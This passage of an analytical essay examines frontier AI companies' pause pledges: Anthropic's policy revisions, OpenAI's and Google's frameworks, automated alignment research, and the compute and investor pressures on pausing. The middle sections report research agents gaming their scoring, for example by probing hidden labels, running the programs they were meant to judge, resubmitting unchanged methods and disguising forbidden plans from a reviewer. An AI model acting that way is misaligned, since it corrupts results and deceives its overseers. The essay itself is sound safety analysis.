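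Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to continue, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to promote regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy can approve it alone. These requirements make it harder to continue without giving reasons, but no level of risk in a report obliges the company to stop.

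### When Anthropic must still delay

Two delay commitments remain, in an appendix on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines much as it defines its AI research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If competitors do have such models or soon will, Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk, and only until its own precautions match theirs. Under the same appendix, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could afford, Anthropic would make a significant effort to catch up but would not necessarily delay anything.

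| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it must do with a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| None will soon have one | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained or its lead is no longer significant |
| Some have or soon will have one, and all of those can contain the risk | Delay until its precautions match theirs |
| Some have or soon will have one, and at least one of those cannot contain the risk | No required delay |
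| Too little to tell | No required delay |

The third row describes a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy for. The fourth row's scenario may be the most common, since the company admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the appendix does not require it to delay when it cannot tell how its rivals are doing.

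The first row also limits how long a delay can last. If the nearest rival is four months behind, the duty to delay ends before the four months are up, even if Anthropic still cannot show that its model is safe. That may not be enough time to solve a hard alignment problem.

Anthropic's declaration in November probably met the first half of the first condition, because Anthropic expected future models to double its pace of progress. The second half required clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic could hardly have had that evidence, because OpenAI was reporting strong progress toward its automated researcher and Google was letting agents run their own experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still listed the appendix in its table of contents.

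Version 3.1, from 2 April, added that Anthropic could still refrain from training or deploying models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is accurate because any company is free to stop its own work. The addition indicates Anthropic's intentions but sets no condition that anyone could hold the company to.

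### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argues that a company pausing alone may make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and those that had stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

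Anthropic also cited its experience with the old policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the studies finished. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly.

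Some of the higher safeguards also required more than any single company could achieve alone. The research institute RAND had described its top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its pledge on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, since readers can at least see when a promise has been openly withdrawn.

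Karnofsky supported the change and, according to Mowshowitz, thought that making specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. In his own post, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from what he called a "binding ourselves to the mast" approach. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding in this way, although its text had always allowed for revision.

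The argument about rivals is weaker than it looks, because it depends on Anthropic having no effect on their pace. Amodei has conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leading company's progress pushes the others to go faster, a pause by that company should slow them somewhat. There will also nearly always be a less careful competitor, so a company could use the same argument to continue whether its next model was slightly or extremely risky. Anthropic's appendix does little to prevent this, because a careless rival cancels the duty to delay however great the danger is.

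Critics on LessWrong replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The company's own language supports them, since it used the word "commitment" and had wanted the policy to make safeguards a requirement for training and launching models. Karnofsky is right about what the text allowed, but a reader could reasonably have taken the revision clause as a precaution for unusual circumstances, and Anthropic invoked the clause's reasoning before those circumstances had arisen.

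Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He credits the company for announcing the change before the promises came due, but he expects it to make trust harder to establish, both among companies and between companies and governments. That is a serious problem for a policy justified on the grounds that safety needs collective action. The old pledge had helped bring some about, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its publication. A rival that Anthropic now asks to slow down can point out that Anthropic withdrew its own promise before it became hard to keep.

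Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as a plan of action with no real commitments. He agrees with fellow commentator Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations even while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. The alternative reading is that a company should not promise what it will not do. But Anthropic could have narrowed the old pledge instead of dropping it, for example by promising to pause for a fixed period at each threshold whatever its rivals did.

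### The promises of November 2026

In November, Anthropic was still considering the policy change to preserve human control that it had mentioned in its prospectus. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may lose visibility" into processes that people could then find difficult to understand and control. After declaring the threshold met, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

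The 14-day wait that Amodei announced on 30 November is a firmer promise because, unlike the appendix on competitors, it does not depend on what rivals do. Tech Trenches contrasts it with Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same, which the blogger considered a promise Anthropic would never have to keep.

The new wording, too, gives Anthropic ways to avoid waiting. Because the wait is an experiment, Anthropic can end it at any time. The company also judges for itself whether a model advances the frontier and therefore has to wait. The wait is also short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

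Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a much more dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. Six 90-day waits would add 540 days, or about a year and a half, which would give safety researchers much more time.

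Amodei's essay also contains the broadest promise to stop that Anthropic has made. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that AI can be made safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be made safe nor why he thinks Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. The promise has no exception for rivals, but it applies only if Anthropic's leaders give up the belief that justifies the company's existence.

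### OpenAI's and Google's exits

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced this with the present halt rule. It also says that if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that risk area.

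OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has such a system, judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause does not mention the halt, but a lower safeguard standard would be easier to specify, so the halt could end sooner.

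As written, OpenAI's commitment is harder to escape than Anthropic's. If OpenAI cannot find out what a rival has built, its requirements stay in force, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay never begins if Anthropic lacks that information. The difference matters for AI research automation because a company may use a self-improving system internally for months before outsiders learn of it.

The condition about overall risk should also be harder to meet for self-improvement than for weapons. If a rival's product already helps anyone who asks to make a biological weapon, withholding a second such product may prevent little harm. A second company automating its research, however, adds another chance of losing control of a model. If each company had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 10 percent to 19 percent. The same reasoning counts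 against Anthropic if it justifies automating research by pointing to riskier competitors.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated back to 2023, and that OpenAI denied its new safety measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. The timing is worrying because a company can avoid ever reaching a threshold by revising it as its models get close. However, two weeks later OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks under the 2025 text, when it could have waited for a more lenient one.

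The safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI had added by November give it more chances to stop a dangerous model. They also make OpenAI rely more on case-by-case judgement, much as Anthropic did when it replaced its lists of required safeguards with strong arguments. The change may lead to better decisions, but outsiders will find it harder to say that the company has broken a rule.

OpenAI's general promise to slow or stop development has the same weakness, because it does not define unacceptable risk. However, it has no exception for competitors, and it covers dangers that the thresholds do not.

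Google DeepMind weakened its wording before Anthropic did. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In the February 2025 version, it said only that its response might include a pause. Google also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. This was a precedent for Anthropic's division between its own plans and its industry recommendations, although Anthropic gives more detail about when it would still delay.

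### What a promise is worth when its maker can amend it

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can withdraw a promise without advance notice, at the suggestion of the chief executive who would have to carry it out.

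Anthropic needs the trust's approval to rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, but the board can remove that requirement after only consulting the trust. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This strengthens scrutiny of Anthropic's reasoning but doesn't give the trust more formal say over the policy.

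A promise that can be amended still has some value. It makes safeguards the default, so somebody has to propose dropping them and defend the decision. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological weapons misuse, and the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it could not rule out that a model needed them. Publishing the text also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers noticed the ambiguity in version 3.0's research threshold, and the company corrected it within six weeks.

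Anthropic says, however, that it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, and that this might not be true of higher levels. Anthropic kept the pledge while doing so was affordable and withdrew it when it expected costs to rise. Stopping an automated researcher would probably cost a company more than any other safeguard, so the ASL-3 experience is little evidence of whether one would do it.

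The harm to Anthropic from withdrawing the pledge was also tolerable. The company drew unfavourable headlines and angered people who had believed the old policy, but it completed a record-breaking share sale nine months later. Nobody knows how much more it would have raised, or how many more researchers it would have hired, had it kept the pledge. But the episode suggests that the reputational damage from amending a promise in advance is small compared with what a leading AI company stands to gain.

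Breaking the new policy secretly would be difficult. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular staff, lets employees report suspected violations anonymously, and has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Because that review covers procedures rather than outcomes, it could show whether Anthropic published its reports on time and obtained the right approvals, but not whether it should have paused.

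A notice period would make an amendable promise considerably stronger. If the 2025 policy had required a year's notice before Anthropic could weaken a commitment to pause, the old pledge would have remained in force until February 2027. In November 2026, with its research accelerating and its share sale about to begin, the company would have had to pause unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate for any model that crossed one of the old thresholds. Somebody outside the company would also need the power to stop the board from abolishing the notice period itself.

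## Automated safety research as a reason not to pause

Companies that want to weaken a pause pledge usually point to their rivals. Another argument would apply even to a company without any. An automated AI researcher could do the safety work that makes further progress safe, so stopping might delay the solution along with the danger. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align AI systems far more capable than people.
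2. Human researchers are too few, or too slow, to solve the problem before such systems arrive.
3. A system that can do AI research can also do alignment research.
4. The capability that triggers a pause is therefore also the means of ending it safely.

Few people in the field dispute the first premise. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", which is why it trains its models without live internet access. Most disagreement is about the third premise and what follows from it.

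### From Superalignment to the automated researcher

The idea is older than OpenAI's 2028 goal. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Developers align models partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the models were much smarter than the judges. The team would instead build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the first step as building a "trustworthy" researcher, so the team had to align this system before relying on it for the rest of the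 work.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and then joined Anthropic. The idea persisted at both companies. In September 2026, OpenAI said one reason to build an automated AI researcher was that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

In 2023, the system's only purpose was alignment research. OpenAI is now building a general AI researcher that it could also assign to alignment, so its plan depends much more on the third premise.

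### The weak-to-strong experiment

Leike helped to test that premise at Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a small version of the problem of supervising something smarter than oneself. A weak model stands in for the human supervisors and labels training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels, and the researcher's task is to help it do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

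(student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result).

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. On a task about which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own sandbox and a vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared their findings and code. They recovered 0.97 of the gap in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

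The comparison favored the agents. At eight hours a day, the two humans would have worked about 112 hours in total. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which makes it easier to find a method that happens to suit the test. The methods' results on new tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding.

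The agents' work did not transfer well to a production model. Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the technical account it identifies the method as one that had recovered only 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may never have been tested on Sonnet 4. The researchers attributed the result partly to their simple setup. They also found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

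The agents cheated too, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden labels by changing a single answer and checking whether their score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, which was easier because people could still understand what the agents had done.

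### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied a task closer to the everyday work of aligning a model. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got about half an hour of training on a single GPU.

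The scoring made shortcuts difficult. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents. On that benchmark, the leading method improved on the untreated model for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

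The improvements could still leave most of a problem unsolved. When the researchers reran the sycophancy work to test which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score in one comparison and 29 percent in another.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. But only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. Their score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine. That would still do a lot to relieve a shortage of researchers, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPUs, while the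 human participants received $150.

A smaller experiment is especially relevant to a pause because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent for alignment in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released model, after Anthropic's full process, scored 72 percent. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than two months of progress at the industry's recent pace, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

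### Alignment research without a score

In both studies, the agents had a number to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important alignment research has no such number. They point out that a capabilities researcher can train a model and measure whether it has improved, while nobody can safely give a very powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Alignment researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about behaviour they have not observed. Some dangerous failures may not have a benchmark at all, because weaker models never showed them or showed them only slightly.

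People often judge such questions badly, and automation could make their mistakes harder to find. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

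Even if each safety paper is good, a developer can reach the wrong conclusion by treating related papers as independent evidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding hostile goals. Its agents write ten papers, each of which is twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is safe, and all ten are reassuring. The odds in favour of safety are now 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1) if the papers are independent, but only 2 to 1 if they all depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would put the risk at about one in a thousand when it was one in three. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare.

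An agent that isn't malicious could be excellent at capabilities research, where benchmarks reveal its mistakes, and still produce alignment research that is persuasive but wrong. The third premise may therefore be true of some alignment research but not of the most important part.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He suggests starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the more conceptual work safely. Anthropic has a similar hope for weak-to-strong supervision. If agents found methods that worked across many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents for tasks that people cannot grade reliably. This order is sensible, but it depends on methods working outside the setting where agents found them, and the methods Anthropic's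 agents found did not do so consistently.

### Help from a system that may not be trustworthy

A developer would pause because it could not be sure that its system was safe, and would then rely on that same system to help make it safe. This can work for some tasks. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. A training method that reduces deception on a hidden test is also useful, though the test may miss a flaw that the method's inventor concealed on purpose.

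Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In two thirds of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system with a strong reason to deceive its developer might cheat less often but do more harm.

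Small risks also accumulate if each generation of models helps to judge whether the next is safe. If every judgement has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 percent. A single mistake could let an untrustworthy model help assess its successors. Pausing between generations gives people time to look for such mistakes before building on them.

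### Whether safety research keeps pace

Even trustworthy agents may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate. He thinks restraint would be extremely important even if developers succeeded in automating alignment.

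Safety experiments may also take longer. With half-hour training runs, an agent can fit dozens of trials into 48 hours. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial takes two days, the agent can run only one in the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

Even a large speed-up in safety research may not be enough if capabilities research speeds up more. Suppose that a new generation of models takes 12 months of capabilities research, and that making it safe takes 12 months of work done alongside. Agents then make capabilities research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The next generation is ready after four months but the safety work takes six, so safety research falls two months further behind with every generation.

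The company could close this gap by waiting two months per generation, or by moving agents and computing power to safety research until both kinds of research took equally long. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cover about a quarter of the gap, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would cover all of it.

The real gap could be far larger. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, do not think companies are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. They believe very low risk would require many years of slowdown, and they want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If they are right, waiting a few months between generations would be far too short.

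### Stopping everything except safety research

A company could stop making more capable models and still use the automated researcher it already has for safety research, with a fixed share of its computing power set aside for that purpose. This would speed up safety research, which had fallen behind, without also speeding up capabilities research.

Companies did something like this in 2026, though only in part. OpenAI moved resources toward safety during its summer pause, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). When Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, it moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were still moving, according to UA.News. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called the transfers costly to Anthropic,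 which makes them better evidence of a change in priorities than the postponement itself.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as safety research. In the weak-to-strong experiment, success meant getting a strong model to perform better without correct labels. Such a method could help people supervise advanced AI, but it could also help a company build a better product more cheaply. Better tools for finding faults in training runs have the same two uses. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, a company that decided for itself what counts could continue much of its capabilities research.

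A rule about results would be easier to apply than one about researchers' intentions. Under such a rule, safety teams could train small models and modify existing ones during the pause, but could not produce a model that beat the company's best on an agreed set of capability tests. They might still make discoveries that sped up capabilities research afterwards. Banning all work that could lead to them would rule out much useful safety research, so some are probably unavoidable.

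The fixed share of computing power also needs a careful definition. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety research 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date". If its computing power later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the total. A stronger commitment would set a percentage of current computing power and count what safety researchers actually used.

The most useful evidence that such a pause was real would be computing records for the whole company, sorted by project. Records for a single restricted model would not be enough, because researchers could move their work to other models, as OpenAI's did with much of theirs when the company restricted Astra. In a real pause, training aimed at greater capability would fall across all models, and the company would use the freed computers to serve customers or do safety research, or leave them idle. The company would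 also need to list the permitted projects before the pause began, so that it could not later relabel other projects as permitted.

Capability scores would provide a further check. The company's best internal model should not improve during the pause, and its next model should arrive later or be less capable than the earlier trend predicted. If a company said it had paused for six months and then immediately released a model that matched the old trend, it probably kept working on capabilities, though one model would not prove this because progress is uneven. Most of this evidence concerns unreleased models and private records, so outsiders would need access to them.

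### Before and after the threshold

Automated alignment research is a good reason not to pause too early. If agents make safety research four times as fast, a one-month pause with them produces as much research as a four-month pause without them. A company that can pause only briefly should therefore wait until its agents can make good use of the time, if it can get that far safely. This is also an argument against any pledge that would require a company to switch off safe and useful models.

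The argument is much weaker once a company reaches the threshold. OpenAI's halt rule applies to a model capable of fully automated AI research. If that model can already do alignment research, as the third premise implies, the company does not need a more capable one to get started. If it cannot, the third premise is false, and the company has little reason to assume that the next model will be any better at it. The argument does not justify continuing to develop more capable models in either case. If agents make each month of safety research more productive, stopping at this point is more valuable than stopping earlier.

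OpenAI's rule, read literally, would let the halted model do safety research. The safeguards would have to be strong, because that same model would have prompted the halt.

A company could reply that some failures appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. That may be true, but it supports only one small, closely guarded step after dealing with the failures in the current model, not continuous development.

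The argument therefore affects when a company should pause and what it should do during the pause, but it is not a reason to abandon the pledge. A company that relies on this argument should be willing to say how much of its automated researcher's work will go to safety. OpenAI named a share of its computing power for safety in 2023, but it did not name a share in its September 2026 account of the automated researcher.

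## Investors, compute contracts and directors' duties

Anthropic's draft prospectus also told investors that safer AI requires more capable AI. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls this the document's central paradox, because more capable systems are more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways. People who buy shares on that basis will expect more capable models.

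Three financial and legal pressures could discourage Anthropic from pausing. It has told shareholders how it plans to succeed, it must pay for computing power whether or not it trains models, and its directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. These pressures differ greatly in strength, and the legal duties are weaker than people often assume.

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, for a total of $81.3 billion. Existing holders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic itself was due to receive about $79.4 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times). The offer price valued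 the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz's detailed review of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan. He takes the phrase to mean recursive self-improvement, and by his account Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company was therefore raising money to reach a capability close to its own safety threshold, and it soon told the same investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

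More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A pause would not necessarily cost the company that much revenue, because many of those customers had probably switched from an older Claude model and might have kept using it. But freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the proprietary ones, and some are much cheaper. If they kept improving while Anthropic paused for three months, most of that lead would disappear.

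Anthropic has given investors and the public different impressions of whether it would slow down alone. InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June offer to slow down depended on rivals verifiably doing the same. Mowshowitz found much the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators but made other measures depend on the rest of the industry. On the first day of trading, however, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He said Anthropic would not give in to business pressure, and he did not mention rivals.

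Investors had already bought their shares when Amodei made this promise. The prospectus is better evidence of what they agreed to, and it gave Anthropic some room to pause. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes another warning that Claude increasingly does Anthropic's research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine it.

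After these warnings, a shareholder would find it hard to argue that a pause for safety surprised them. Anthropic also disclosed its six-week pretraining delay in the prospectus, and investors still paid more than the expected price. This suggests that investors will tolerate some delay if a company tells them about it in advance. It is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer pause, since six weeks is short and buyers may have expected the company to catch up.

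Anthropic's statements to investors therefore create more commercial pressure than legal pressure. If growth disappoints investors, the share price may fall, which would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to attract staff with shares.

### What Anthropic has to pay

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $417 billion to $895 billion, mainly because they include different contracts. The Wall Street Journal, which saw a draft of the prospectus, put the cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion. By the time Anthropic published the prospectus, its deal with Microsoft had grown from $31 billion to $44.9 billion and its deal with Google had grown slightly. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* therefore gives more than $475 billion for computing agreements, and more than $750 billion with chip leases included.

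Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the contracts individually, so readers can derive the higher figure from the lower one.

| Commitment | Amount, $ billion | Running total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip-rental deals with Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda | 475.8 | 475.8 |
| Leases of Google-designed chips from Broadcom | 161.2 | 637.0 |
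| More of these chips from Google and other providers, 2028–2031 (estimate) | 125–150 | 762–787 |
| AMD chips (expected, with no fixed dollar commitment) | 20 | 782–807 |

The $450 billion and $800 billion figures are compatible because the lower one covers renting computing power, mostly from cloud companies, and the higher one adds leased equipment and expected purchases. Anthropic left its own total blank in October but gave it in an amended filing on 2 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports it as $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The total presumably includes deals that the company had not described individually.

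Some of these commitments are conditional or can be cancelled. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if it uses none of their computers, but it pays Nscale only for capacity that Nscale has delivered. It can leave the SpaceXAI deal at short notice from early 2027. Reuters had used an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus to estimate the commitments at $518 billion. About 80 percent of that sum could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

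Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, which Anthropic can easily afford. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and has since raised $79.4 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to six technology companies. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, though Anthropic also has other expenses.

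The later payments are much harder to cover. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. It can therefore comfortably pay for these contracts only if its revenue keeps growing, and it expects much of that growth to come from new models. A pause of a few months would not threaten its solvency, but one lasting several years might, unless it could renegotiate the contracts or sell the spare computing power.

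### The cost of a three-month pause

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under this arrangement once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. If it stopped using these chips for three months, it would still owe

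3 × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion.

The $9.3 billion is about 7 percent of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June 2026. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then give notice on the first day of a longer pause and owe roughly the same $9.3 billion however long the pause lasted. But it would lose computing power that is hard to replace, and SpaceXAI could use the chips for its own Grok models.

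A pause costs Anthropic the value of the research it gives up, minus the value of whatever it does with the computers instead. The $9.3 billion is a misleading measure of that cost, because Anthropic would owe the money even if it kept training.

Anthropic could sell the computing capacity that a pause in research freed. It runs its computers as one shared resource and has said that customers want more computing power than it can supply. At most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, so a pause could free a large amount of capacity. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power. At that rate, it could recover the $9.3 billion by selling less than half of the SpaceXAI capacity to customers. This estimate is optimistic, because Anthropic might have to cut prices to find enough new customers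 and would have to pay resellers their share. Still, a short pause could leave it with more cash than if it had continued its research.

The cost could also be much higher than $9.3 billion, because a company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn for many years. At the offer price, a 0.6 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost its shareholders about $9 billion, and a 5 percent fall would cost them $75 billion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price on their first day, so a 5 percent move after a pause was announced would be unremarkable.

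These losses would not reduce Anthropic's cash, but they would matter to shareholders who have a say in whether to pause. The value of the next model is therefore a stronger reason to continue than the computing bills. The bills matter more in a long pause, when older models bring in less revenue and the company still has to pay for the capacity it ordered.

### What the law lets directors decide

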